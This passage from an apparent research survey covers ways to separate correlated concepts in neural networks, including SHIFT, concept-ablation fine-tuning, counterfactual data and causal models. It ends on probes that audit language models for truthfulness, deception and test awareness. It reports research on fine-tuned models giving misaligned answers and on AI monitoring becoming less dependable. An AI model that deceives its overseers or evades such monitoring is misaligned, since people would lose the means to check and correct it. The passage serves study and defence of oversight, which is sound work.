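Marking where a concept appears in an image doesn't separate it from other concepts that share the same pixels. If every dark wing in the data is also striped, a predictor restricted to the wing can still use the stripes to predict "dark". Jayaraman and colleagues note that attributes overlap in this way more often than objects do, because a brown object may also be round and shiny, whereas each pixel belongs to only one object. They add that attributes are harder to mark, and give "pointiness" as an example. For colour and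 stripes, it may help to restrict the kind of feature the predictor receives instead of the feature's position. A predictor that receives only the wing's average colour can't detect stripes.

### Forcing directions apart

Another way to separate concepts is to change how they are represented after the network has been trained. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* represents each concept as a direction in the network's activations, pointing from examples without the concept to examples with it. Correlated concepts tend to have similar directions, so the method adds a penalty for directions that are not at right angles:

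$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{concept}}+\alpha\,\bigl\lVert CC^{\top}-I\bigr\rVert_F^2$$

The first term measures how well the directions fit the concept labels. The rows of $C$ are the directions, scaled to length 1, so $CC^{\top}$ contains the cosine of the angle between each pair. $I$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The penalty is zero when all the directions are at right angles to each other.

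In one experiment, the researchers added a timestamp to 40% of pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half of the stamped pictures and a tenth of the unstamped ones. A network trained to recognise blond hair learned to use the timestamp. Removing the ordinary timestamp direction from its activations helped slightly on stamped pictures but greatly reduced accuracy on clean ones. When the researchers instead removed the direction found by the new method, the network did well on both.

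This experiment had examples of boxes without timestamps and timestamps without boxes. Without such examples, requiring the two directions to be at right angles doesn't determine which direction belongs to which concept. Suppose a network describes each bird photograph with two numbers. The first is 1 for dark wings and −1 for light wings, and the second is 1 for water and −1 for land. If wings and habitat always agree, every photograph is at (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Using the direction (1, 0) for "dark wings" and (0, 1) for "water" then classifies every photograph correctly, but swapping the two directions does too, with the same loss.

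The researchers check their directions with the AUC, the ranking score described earlier, but both versions would score perfectly on these photographs. They also warn that a very large $\alpha$ will probably produce random directions at right angles to each other.

### Letting people choose among discovered features

A person who knows what two concepts mean may be able to separate them even when the labels can't. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) points out that nearly all earlier remedies, including weighting and group-robust training, need some labelled examples in which the unwanted cue is less predictive than the intended one. The paper introduces a method, SHIFT, that doesn't need such examples.

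They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to distinguish professors from nurses in short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They then changed the classifier in four steps:

1. They used sparse autoencoders to divide the model's activations into features, and estimated how much each feature affected the classifier. They kept the 67 features with the largest effects.
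2. They inspected each feature by looking at the general text that activated it most and the words it made more likely. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted words associated with women.
3. They set those 55 features to zero.
4. As an optional last step, they trained the edited classifier further on the same biographies.

The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so a classifier that ignored gender would agree with the gender labels 50% of the time.

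| Classifier | Agrees with profession | Agrees with gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Concept bottleneck probing, the alternative in the second row, predicts only from how similar the model's activations are to a list of named concepts. With further training, SHIFT did about as well overall as a classifier trained on balanced data. SHIFT needed autoencoder features because the researchers could interpret almost none of the model's individual neurons. Even when they used the balanced data to choose 55 neurons to remove, accuracy on profession reached only 75.5%.

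Human judgement and general text supplied the information missing from the labels. In general text, a feature for gender can appear without any mention of nurses or professors. The method would have trouble with a feature that represented both gender and profession.

#### Later tests of SHIFT

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judge with a language model and added a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, and a set of Amazon reviews. They measured how much of the possible improvement in accuracy the method achieved:

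$$S=\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}}-A_{\text{before}}}$$

$A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the accuracies before and after removing the features, and $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the misleading correlation. Marks and colleagues' result without further training gives a ratio of (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

Karvonen and colleagues found that removing features improved biased classifiers based on both models. But the automatic judge agreed only moderately with human ratings (0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and it tended to miss features related to a concept.

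*SAEBench* (2025) included an automated version in a standard set of tests for autoencoders. Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that this version often gave misleading results. Karvonen and colleagues had reported that scores rose on average as autoencoders trained, but in Chanin's experiments some scores fell. On synthetic data, scores were negatively correlated with the autoencoders' true quality when many features were removed. Chanin concludes that researchers should not use the test to compare autoencoders.

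For one widely used autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the average score was 0.17 with ten features removed and 0.35 with 500, far below 0.86. A classifier can therefore improve even when the autoencoder hasn't separated the two concepts cleanly. The scores don't measure how well people would have done, because the automated test selects features using labels for the unwanted concept.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (June 2026) repeated the profession task on three models, the largest of them Gemma-2-9B. It found relevant features with sparse regression, which takes less computation than SHIFT's method, and reported comparable performance. SHIFT's approach therefore isn't limited to very small models, but the evidence still relies heavily on one set of biographies.

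### Removing concepts during fine-tuning

SHIFT edits a classifier after training. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), introduced by Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, removes chosen concepts from a language model's activations while it is being trained on a new task. If $v$ is a direction of length 1 that represents the unwanted concept, the standard way to remove it from an activation $h$ is

$$h \leftarrow h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

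The model then can't lower its training loss by using that direction.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, compare CAFT with their own method. Their first test used examples of insecure code. Betley and colleagues had found in 2025 that training a model on such code could make it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute this to a correlation in the training data, in which every example contained both insecure code and signs of a malicious author, leaving it unclear which of the two the model should learn. Betley and colleagues did not find these misaligned answers when the same code was presented as educational.

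| Training of a 32-billion-parameter model | Misaligned answers | Insecure code, the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with sparse autoencoders | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, three passes through the data | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The two CAFT versions differ in how they find candidate directions. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. The percentages of misaligned answers exclude incoherent answers. The original model wrote insecure code 39.9% of the time. The CAFT figures appear to come from the earlier study, so other differences in training may explain part of the gap.

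GRASP is Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' own method. They argue that removing a concept entirely goes too far, because the concept may have legitimate uses. They think it is enough to stop fine-tuning from making the model rely on it more. They fine-tune the model normally and find the strongest single pattern in the resulting weight changes. They then start again and remove that pattern from every update.

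The method doesn't require anyone to label or choose a concept, but it assumes that the unwanted concept causes the strongest and most consistent change, while the intended task causes many smaller ones. A hidden malicious author may fit this assumption, but an ordinary correlation between wings and habitat probably wouldn't. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't apply when the correlation is natural.

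They also tested both kinds of intervention on a smaller model trained on bad medical advice. Removing a direction from the activations during training reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 1.3%, while GRASP reduced them to 0.5%. In this test both methods used directions found without labels, so the results are little evidence of how well people choose concepts for CAFT.

#### When the unwanted behaviour returns

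A model can also learn to represent a blocked concept in another way. In one of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' experiments on insecure code, which blocked updates along a direction found using labels, 0.6% of answers were misaligned after one pass through the data and 3.3% after two. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which tested discouraging changes to selected features during fine-tuning, also found that misalignment returned with extended training. A good result early in training is therefore weak evidence that the model will keep ignoring the unwanted cue.

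It also matters when the features are removed. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) tested a model that reproduced what its training data warned against. Setting four selected features to zero during generation left the rate of unwanted behaviour at 88%, but fine-tuning with the selected features set to zero reduced it to 0%. SHIFT worked without retraining, but it changed which features a linear classifier could use. Here the behaviour seems to have been spread across the model's weights.

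#### Naming the unwanted cue

People can also describe the unwanted cue in the training prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a language model to rate the sentiment of reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4. The training prompt told the model to rely on this pattern. The model is meant to learn to use the cue only when instructed to. On reviews with the opposite pattern, the best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Prompts that named an unrelated concept, such as shoe size, worked much less well, so someone has to identify the right cue first.

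Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, help people do this for preference data, which teach a language model which of two answers is better. They use autoencoder features to find concepts that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, and let users decide which concepts the model should not learn. Training can then filter out the examples that teach the concept, name it in the prompt, shift the model's activations along its direction, or subtract a score for it from the reward:

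$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s_u(x,y)$$

Here $r$ is the original reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $s_u$ measures how strongly the answer expresses the unwanted concept $u$. To test these methods, Bhalla and colleagues altered the data for 5% of prompts to teach traits such as overconfidence. The methods generally reduced these traits substantially, but filtering individual words was less reliable for traits spread throughout an answer.

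The theory assumes that the rewarded behaviours are statistically independent, but correlated concepts are not. Suppose confident answers are usually correct, and the score for "confident" depends partly on correctness. Subtracting that score would then lower the reward for correct answers too, even if the user had chosen the right concept to remove.

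## Do counterfactual examples and causal models separate the concepts?

If a collection has no mismatched examples, someone can make them by copying existing examples and changing one concept. For instance, if every dark-winged bird in the 1,000 photographs is on water and every light-winged bird is on land, an editor can copy each photograph and change only the wing colour.

| | On water | On land |
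|---|---|---|
| Dark wings | 500 originals | 500 edited copies |
| Light wings | 500 edited copies | 500 originals |

Adding the copies lowers the correlation from 1 to 0. It would also drop to 0 from 0.8, because the copies reverse the numbers of dark and light wings in each habitat. Each copy shows the same lake or field as its original but has the opposite wing label, so a predictor that ignores the wing must get one of the two wrong.

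The weak point is the editor: if it also changes the lake when it changes the wings, the copies bring the old correlation back.

### The causal concept effect

Interventions can also test a network that is already trained. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the causal concept effect as the average change in a classifier's output when someone sets a concept to "present" rather than "absent":

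$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(I)\mid do(C=1)\bigr]-\mathbb E\bigl[f(I)\mid do(C=0)\bigr]$$

Here $f(I)$ is the output for image $I$, and $do$ means that someone set the value of concept $C$ instead of observing it. Without the $do$, the formula gives the observed difference in output between images that contain the concept and images that don't. These images also differ in everything correlated with the concept.

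The three imaginary "dark wings" predictors from the start show how much the two measures can differ. The table gives the influence of habitat on each predictor's output.

| Predictor | Observed difference, φ = 0.8 | Observed difference, φ = 1 | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to water only | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Responds to wing, slightly to water | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Responds to wing only | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0 |

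At a correlation of 1, the observed difference can't distinguish the three. The causal effect is the same at every correlation, provided someone can change only the habitat. Goyal and colleagues list this as an assumption and note that it can fail when concepts exclude each other. For example, making a small bird medium-sized also means it is no longer small.

To check their estimates, the researchers made images in which they could change one concept exactly. In one set, a classifier distinguished horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the bars were red or green. In another, it distinguished bathrooms from showers, and some images had an unrelated object pasted in. The researchers then estimated the concept's effect without using these exact changes. They used a variational autoencoder that generates an image from a class, a concept value and a random code. It produced either pairs of new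 images that differed only in the concept value, or altered copies of real images.

| Task | Concept present in each class | Exact effect | New pairs | Altered copies | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60%, 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars | 99%, 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99%, 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Rooms | 60%, 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
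| Rooms | 99%, 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Rooms | 99%, 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

In the first row, the classifier did not use colour. The observed difference was still 0.21, only because more of the red bars were horizontal. TCAV, a popular method that measures how an output responds to movement along a concept's direction in the activations, gave colour a score of 0.76 out of 1.

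Goyal and colleagues chose bathrooms and showers because they are easy to confuse. When the classes were easy to tell apart, the networks ignored the pasted object. This fits the earlier result that networks rely on a correlated cue when the intended one is hard to detect.

New pairs came close to the exact effect in every row, but altered copies often gave about half of it or less. The estimate therefore depends on both the generator and the classifier. Goyal and colleagues warn that a generator can learn the same correlations as a classifier and might add cars when asked to add bicycles. They suggest checking that the effect of the class itself is large and that the effect of a random dummy concept is near zero. Their generator passed both checks on coloured digits. But neither check would reveal the bicycle problem, because a random dummy concept isn't correlated with anything the generator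 could add by mistake.

### Rewriting text by hand

People can edit text without a generator. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones, and negative reviews into positive ones, without unnecessary changes. A revision took about five minutes. The table compares a linear classifier with BERT, a pretrained language model, after training on different sets of reviews.

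| Training reviews | Linear: original | Linear: revised | BERT: original | BERT: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both sets | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The linear classifier trained only on original reviews did no better than chance on the revised ones. It had learned, among other things, to associate "horror" with bad reviews and "romantic" with good ones. The editors had no reason to change such words, so each appeared in both the positive and the negative version of the same review and stopped predicting the label. Nobody had to identify genre as a problem beforehand, whereas SHIFT and inoculation prompting require someone to recognise the unwanted cue.

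BERT trained on both sets was also more accurate on other kinds of text than BERT trained on the same number of original reviews, by 5.1 points on Amazon reviews, 4.1 on Yelp reviews and 3.6 on tweets. It was slightly less accurate on original film reviews.

Editing leaves traces of its own. BERT could tell revised reviews from original ones 77% of the time.

Results were worse for natural language inference, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that adding edited examples helped no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones. Training on the edited examples also made models less reliable on some deliberately difficult examples.

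#### Why edits can hurt

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute this to the limited variety of the edits. Suppose an editor turns a true statement about two children eating into a false one by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears with both labels, just as "horror" did, so the model learns to ignore it. But changing "two" to "three" would also have made the statement false. Training on the edited examples teaches a model to ignore whatever the editor left unchanged, including features that affect the label.

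They prove a version of this for a linear model with genuine and misleading features of equal total strength. Let $m$ be the share of the genuine signal that the edits change. The error is the average squared distance from the ideal predictor, on data where the misleading features carry no information. Working through their assumptions gives

$$\text{error without edits}=\frac16,\qquad \text{error with edits}=\frac{1-m}{2(1+m)}$$

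If the edits change all the genuine features, the error falls to zero. If they change only a quarter of the signal, it rises from 0.17 to 0.30. The two errors are equal at $m$ = 0.5. (Joshi and He state that edits do harm below about 0.77, but their assumptions give 0.5.)

They found the same pattern in real edits. Each row below is a model trained on 1,400 examples, and each column shows results for a different kind of edit.

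| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Models improved on the kind of edit they were trained on and got worse on the others. Training on edits that replaced whole phrases, a broader category, did less harm. But on a second task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, training on edits that replaced words improved results on all five kinds of test.

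Joshi and He found that accuracy on a different collection of sentence pairs rose when they included more kinds of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed. When they added more examples without controlling the variety, the benefit soon levelled off, and ordinary data worked better beyond about 2,000 examples. RoBERTa, the stronger of two pretrained models, scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without.

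The editors also strengthened the original data's correlation between negation and contradiction, because they often produced a contradiction by adding a word such as "not". On a standard set of examples where negation does not indicate contradiction, accuracy was 49.6% after training on the edited examples and 57.5% after training on ordinary data.

Edited bird photographs could have the same problem. If an editor always darkens wings by painting them plain black, a network may learn "plain black" and miss wings that are dark brown or barred, even though the table of counts would look balanced.

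### Edits as a test for language models

Edited text has also become a standard for judging explanations. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers edit the content about food, service, ambiance or noise in 2,299 restaurant reviews, which produced 15,089 texts including the originals. Five other workers labelled each text, and in 99% of cases the majority agreed that the edit had made the intended change.

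The researchers used such pairs to measure how much a model's star rating changed when only the service changed. They then tested whether explanation methods could predict that change without seeing the edited review. No method clearly beat a simple baseline that finds another review with the desired combination of aspects and compares the model's ratings of that review and the original.

The same pairs show how much each aspect affects people's ratings. The table gives the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

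| Aspect | Crowdworkers' rating | BERT's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT ranks the concepts in the right order of importance, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that the model has captured their real effects. But service influences BERT about 45% more than it influences people. One possible reason is that good service often comes with other things diners like, although the experiment didn't test this.

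#### Language models as editors

Hand editing is slow, so researchers have used language models instead. Gat and colleagues (2023) found that edits by a language model predicted effects on CEBaB better than matching did. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter reference and found that matching predicted effects better.

They wrote a causal graph for each of three subjects: applicants' personal statements, descriptions of symptoms, and interviews with nurses about workplace violence. A program draws concept values from the graph, and GPT-4o writes a text that expresses them, following a given template and author persona. To make a counterfactual, the program changes one concept and recalculates everything that depends on it in the graph, then GPT-4o rewrites the text with the same template, persona and random values. The reference counterfactual therefore comes from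 the process that produced the data, so no person has to imagine the change.

| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Concept changes in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Language model edits the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Match by predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Match by a fine-tuned model's representation | 0.34 | 0.74 |

The second column measures how often a method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on a given output. Guessing would score about 0.5, so the edits were no help in ranking the effects. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they imitate human editors well, and human editors wrote CEBaB's reference texts. A plausible edit may differ from the text that the process would have produced. Toker and colleagues' own reference is also synthetic, so the result doesn't show how well either approach would predict the effect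 of real differences between applicants.

### Image editors that repeat the correlation

A model that edits images has to learn from images that contain correlations themselves. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, "male" and "no beard" have a correlation of −0.52, and no woman has a beard. In *Learning Residual Images for Face Attribute Manipulation*, Shen and Liu (2016) used an earlier generator, a VAE-GAN, to add beards to women, and it also made their hair much shorter. Most men in the photographs have short hair, and the generator had evidently learned short hair as part of having a beard.

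Shen and Liu's network outputs only the change, called a residual image, and adds it to the original. A penalty on the total size of the change discourages unnecessary alterations. The network added beards and left the hair almost unchanged. The comparison is based on looking at a handful of pictures. Like marking where a concept is, the method relies on the two concepts being in different places.

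Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, found a similar fault in another generator trained on CelebA. Moving its internal code in the direction that adds glasses also added a hat. They correct the direction with two linear classifiers on the code $z$. If $w_g$ and $w_t$ are the directions of length 1 for glasses and hats, $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between them, and $s_g$ is the glasses score of $z$, the new code is

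$$z'=z-\frac{2s_g}{1-\rho^2}\,(w_g-\rho\,w_t)$$

This reverses the glasses score and leaves the hat score unchanged. Adding the resulting image pairs to the training data improved several measures of fairness between men and women, with similar overall precision.

The formula also implies that the edit has to move the code $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times as far as it would if the directions were at right angles. This factor is 1.7 when $\rho$ is 0.8 and 5 when $\rho$ is 0.98, and no such edit exists when $\rho$ is 1. The more closely the generator links the two concepts, the further the edit must move the code from those the generator can draw.

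#### Current editors

Image-editing models that follow written instructions were trained on far larger datasets, but they still make unrequested changes. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) tested six of them, including Google's Nano Banana, on about a million images. The models made an average of 25 unrequested edits per 100 instructions. Several changed a person's hair colour when asked only for a new hairstyle. Almost all made more unrequested edits to images of men with dark skin and of older people.

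Nair and colleagues see these patterns as signs of spurious correlations in the models. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the edits with correlations in the training data, and some of the patterns may be ordinary imprecision. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) gives a reason to expect spurious correlations: a written prompt doesn't specify which features cause which, so the model relies on which features usually occur together.

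How much this matters depends on what the edits are used for. In the collection where wings and habitat always agree, the editor might also move the bird to the usual habitat for its new wing colour in a fraction $e$ of the copies. The originals and copies together would then have a correlation of exactly $e$. The last column shows the effect of wing colour we would measure with these edits for a predictor that responds only to water. The correct value is 0.

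| Edits that also change the habitat | Correlation in the enlarged collection | Measured effect of wing colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.90 |

An editor that fails a quarter of the time is still very useful for training. At a correlation of 0.25, the wing determines the network's answer if the network identifies it correctly more than 62.5% of the time. Someone has to relabel the habitat in the faulty copies, though, or the "water" output will be trained on pictures of fields labelled as lakes. In an audit, the same editor makes a predictor that never uses the wing look as if it does.

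People who use edited images therefore need to check what else changed. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) scores unrequested changes in race and gender separately from the success of the edit, because an edit can look successful and still make those changes.

#### Editing one direction at a time

In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) try to prevent mixed edits by moving an image's representation in a pretrained network along one direction and then turning the result back into a picture. They point out that earlier fast methods produce a single edit for each classifier. For a blond-hair classifier trained on CelebA, that edit can change hair colour and gender together. Their method produces several edits for each classifier, each meant to change one thing.

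In one test, a classifier distinguished railway freight cars from passenger cars. The method ranked the directions by how often an edit along them changed the classifier's answer, then showed the edits as before-and-after pictures. Graffiti, a shortcut that other researchers had already reported, ranked high, as did the rails, which no one had reported. After a person marks such a direction as irrelevant, the classifier trains on edited pictures with the correct labels. This raised its average accuracy over groups with and without rails from 96.4% to 97.2%.

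The pictures were needed because the directions' names were misleading. The direction called "tracks" represented a view straight down a receding line, and one called "bin" changed the body of the car.

When labels are available, Bender and colleagues can choose the orthogonal directions that best fit the labels. This doesn't help when two concepts always agree, because their columns of labels are identical and the best fit determines only the average of the two directions, not the difference between them.

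### Removing a hidden common cause

In *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (2021), Bahadori and Heckerman take a different approach that needs no edited examples. They suppose that a hidden factor affects both the image and the concept labels. Deep shade, for instance, darkens the picture and also leads annotators to mark light wings as dark. They assume that this factor is unrelated to the final answer $y$, such as the species, and use a technique that economists call instrumental variables:

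1. Replace each concept label $c$ with its average among all examples that have the same answer, $\mathbb E[c\mid y]$. Shade that falls equally on every species can't make these averages differ between species.
2. Train a network to predict those averages from the image.
3. Predict the answer from the network's outputs.

In their synthetic and real-data experiments, this improved the ranking of concepts by how much they contribute to the answer.

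The assumption fails for habitat, because species differ in where they live. If a dark-winged species lives on lakes, every photograph of it gets nearly the same high target for "dark wings", and the lake helps the network predict that target. Averaging also discards the most useful evidence, since an unusual light-winged member of the species gets the same target as the rest. The result is similar to the species-level vote on CUB, where Saralajew and colleagues found that networks used the head to predict concepts about the body. The method can remove a nuisance that is spread evenly across the answers, but not a second concept that is correlated with them.

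### Bottleneck models with a causal graph

Other researchers build the relations between concepts into the model. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) arranges the concepts and the final answer in a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects, instead of feeding all the concepts directly into the answer. The graph comes from the concept labels and background knowledge such as scientific literature. The model predicts the concepts at the start of the graph from the input, then predicts the later concepts and the answer from their causes in the graph. This assumes that the graph is right and that the list of concepts contains the important causes.

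| Data | Ordinary network | Standard bottleneck | Causal bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA) | 75.0% | 71.1% | 74.7% |
| Coloured digits | 91.2% | 93.9% | 94.2% |
| A version of CUB | 60.3% | 56.8% | 58.1% |
| Insurance | 66.8% | 67.1% | 66.4% |

Using the graph reduces accuracy little, if at all, and sometimes recovers accuracy that a standard bottleneck loses. Its main purpose is to make a correction to one concept update the concepts it causes, but not the concepts that cause it.

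Dominici and colleagues introduced causal concept graph models in 2024. These look similar, but the claim is weaker because the graph describes the steps by which the model reaches its own answer, and those need not match the causes in the world. Dominici and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks, and larger gains when users correct intermediate steps.

Both designs make relations between concepts visible, but neither controls how the network derives concept values from the image.

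#### What the graph leaves open

Suppose the correct graph for the birds is that species determines both wing colour and habitat, with no arrow between the two. A model with this graph can still use the lake to judge the wings, because the missing arrow describes the birds, not how the model detects wing colour. Two models can have this same graph while one computes its "dark wings" value from the wing and the other computes it from the lake. If wings and habitat always agree in the data, the two models compare as follows.

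| Test | Reads the wing | Reads the lake |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the collection | 100% | 100% |
| Relations learned between concepts | the same | the same |
| Effect of setting "dark wings" by hand inside the model | the same | the same |
| Change in "dark wings" when an editor repaints the wing | 0.90 | 0 |
| Change in "dark wings" when an editor replaces lake with field | 0 | 0.90 |

Setting a concept's value by hand inside the model is also an intervention, and researchers often describe it with the same $do$ notation. But like the corrections discussed earlier, it bypasses the step where the network predicts the concept from the image, so testing that step requires changing the image.

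A correct graph offers one indirect check if there are mismatched birds. In this graph, wing colour and habitat are unrelated within a species, but a "dark wings" output that responds to the lake would still be related to habitat within each species, so the check would detect it. The check needs labels that vary among birds of the same species, and CUB's voted labels are the same for every bird of a species.

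*LIBERTy* compares models' behavior with a causal graph that is known exactly. In its data on job applicants, changing age shifts the true outcome by 0.91 on the researchers' scale. The outputs of three models fine-tuned on data from that graph shifted by only 0.50 to 0.61, so training on data from the causal process did not make the models reproduce the full effect of age.

Even an exact counterfactual may not show which concepts a model uses if the counterfactual follows the causal graph. In the same data, gender affects an applicant's rating only through other concepts, such as education and work experience, so the program recalculates those when it changes the applicant's gender. The true effect of gender is 0.37, and the three models' responses ranged from 0.36 to 0.43. Those numbers could have come from a model that used only education and experience or from one that relied partly on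 statements about gender.

*Causal-Adapter* (2025) makes the corresponding distinction for images, between edits that change only the chosen attribute and edits that also make the resulting changes to related ones. An editor used to predict what someone will look like at 70 should add wrinkles and turn the hair grey. Testing whether an "old" output depends on the wrinkles or the hair requires adding the wrinkles while leaving the hair brown, even if few people look like that.

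## Why do audits of truthfulness, deception and test awareness in language models meet the same problem?

Auditors want to know whether a language model is telling the truth, trying to deceive someone, or aware of being tested. A common method is to train a probe on the model's activations, as for "dark wings", but with labelled texts instead of photographs. Each label applies to a whole text and tends to correlate with the text's other properties.

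| Audit | How researchers get the labels | What usually comes with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Check statements against known facts | True statements are more probable as text and more widely believed |
| Deception | Tell the model to lie, or give it a role with a reason to lie, and compare its replies with honest ones | The instruction to lie, or a fictional role |
| Test awareness | Take prompts from benchmarks and from real chats, or announce a test in some prompts | Multiple-choice layout, artificial wording |

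If the accompanying property always matches the label, a probe can fit the labels equally well by using either, as with wings and water.

This matters more now because a common way of overseeing AI agents, having one agent review another's actions and written reasoning, is becoming less dependable. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research organisation, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties this review depends on are weakening. The technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, says some are weakening faster than the institute expected. Probes could add evidence that doesn't depend on what a model writes, but only if they detect the properties named in their labels.

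### Truth and probable text

Language models learn by predicting text, so their activations carry information about how probable a text is. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the log probability LLaMA-2-70B gave a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85 for statements of the form "The city of X is in Y" and at 0.95 for translations of Spanish words.

Adding "not" reversed the relation, giving correlations of −0.63 and −0.89. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", the model still considers "France" the most probable country. Negation therefore supplies the mismatched examples:

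| | Probable text | Improbable text |
|---|---|---|
| True | Paris is in France | Paris is not in Japan |
| False | Paris is not in France | Paris is in Japan |

Marks and Tegmark also built a collection of 10,000 texts that state no facts and end in either the most probable next word or the 100th most probable. A probe trained to tell these endings apart also accurately separated true from false statements in the Spanish translations, where probable statements are nearly always true. It did worse than chance on collections where truth and probability are negatively correlated. Probes trained on true and false statements generalised much better, so the activations must contain information about truth beyond the probability of the text.

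Not every good score supports that conclusion. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations, an unrelated subject, but the probable-text probe also did well on those statements.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two earlier probing methods and found that they failed to generalise in very basic ways. One of them failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark suggest that this can happen because a model may represent how closely two things are associated, such as Beijing and China. In statements without "not", close association and truth coincide, so a probe can learn either. A probe that learned association then gives the wrong answer when a statement contains "not".

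*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that a probe's success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. The paper trains probes on affirmative statements and tests them on the negated versions, in models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B. It counts any AUC above 0.5 as success, though a probe with an AUC of 0.55 would be almost useless in an audit.

Marks and Tegmark's results give the proposal some support. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about "larger than" separated along one direction, and those about "smaller than" along the opposite one. In the 70B model, both kinds separated along a common direction. The two explanations are compatible, because affirmative training data fit more than one feature, and a larger model may make a feature that works for both kinds of statement easier to find. Training on statements together with their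 opposites rules out some of these features, and it improved results on other collections of statements.

Negation doesn't separate truth from common belief. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that they can't tell truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Popular misconceptions and little-known facts could supply the missing cases, because people can check whether they are true. An auditor who wants to know whether a model is lying has a harder task, since a false statement may be an honest mistake.

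### Deception and instructions to deceive

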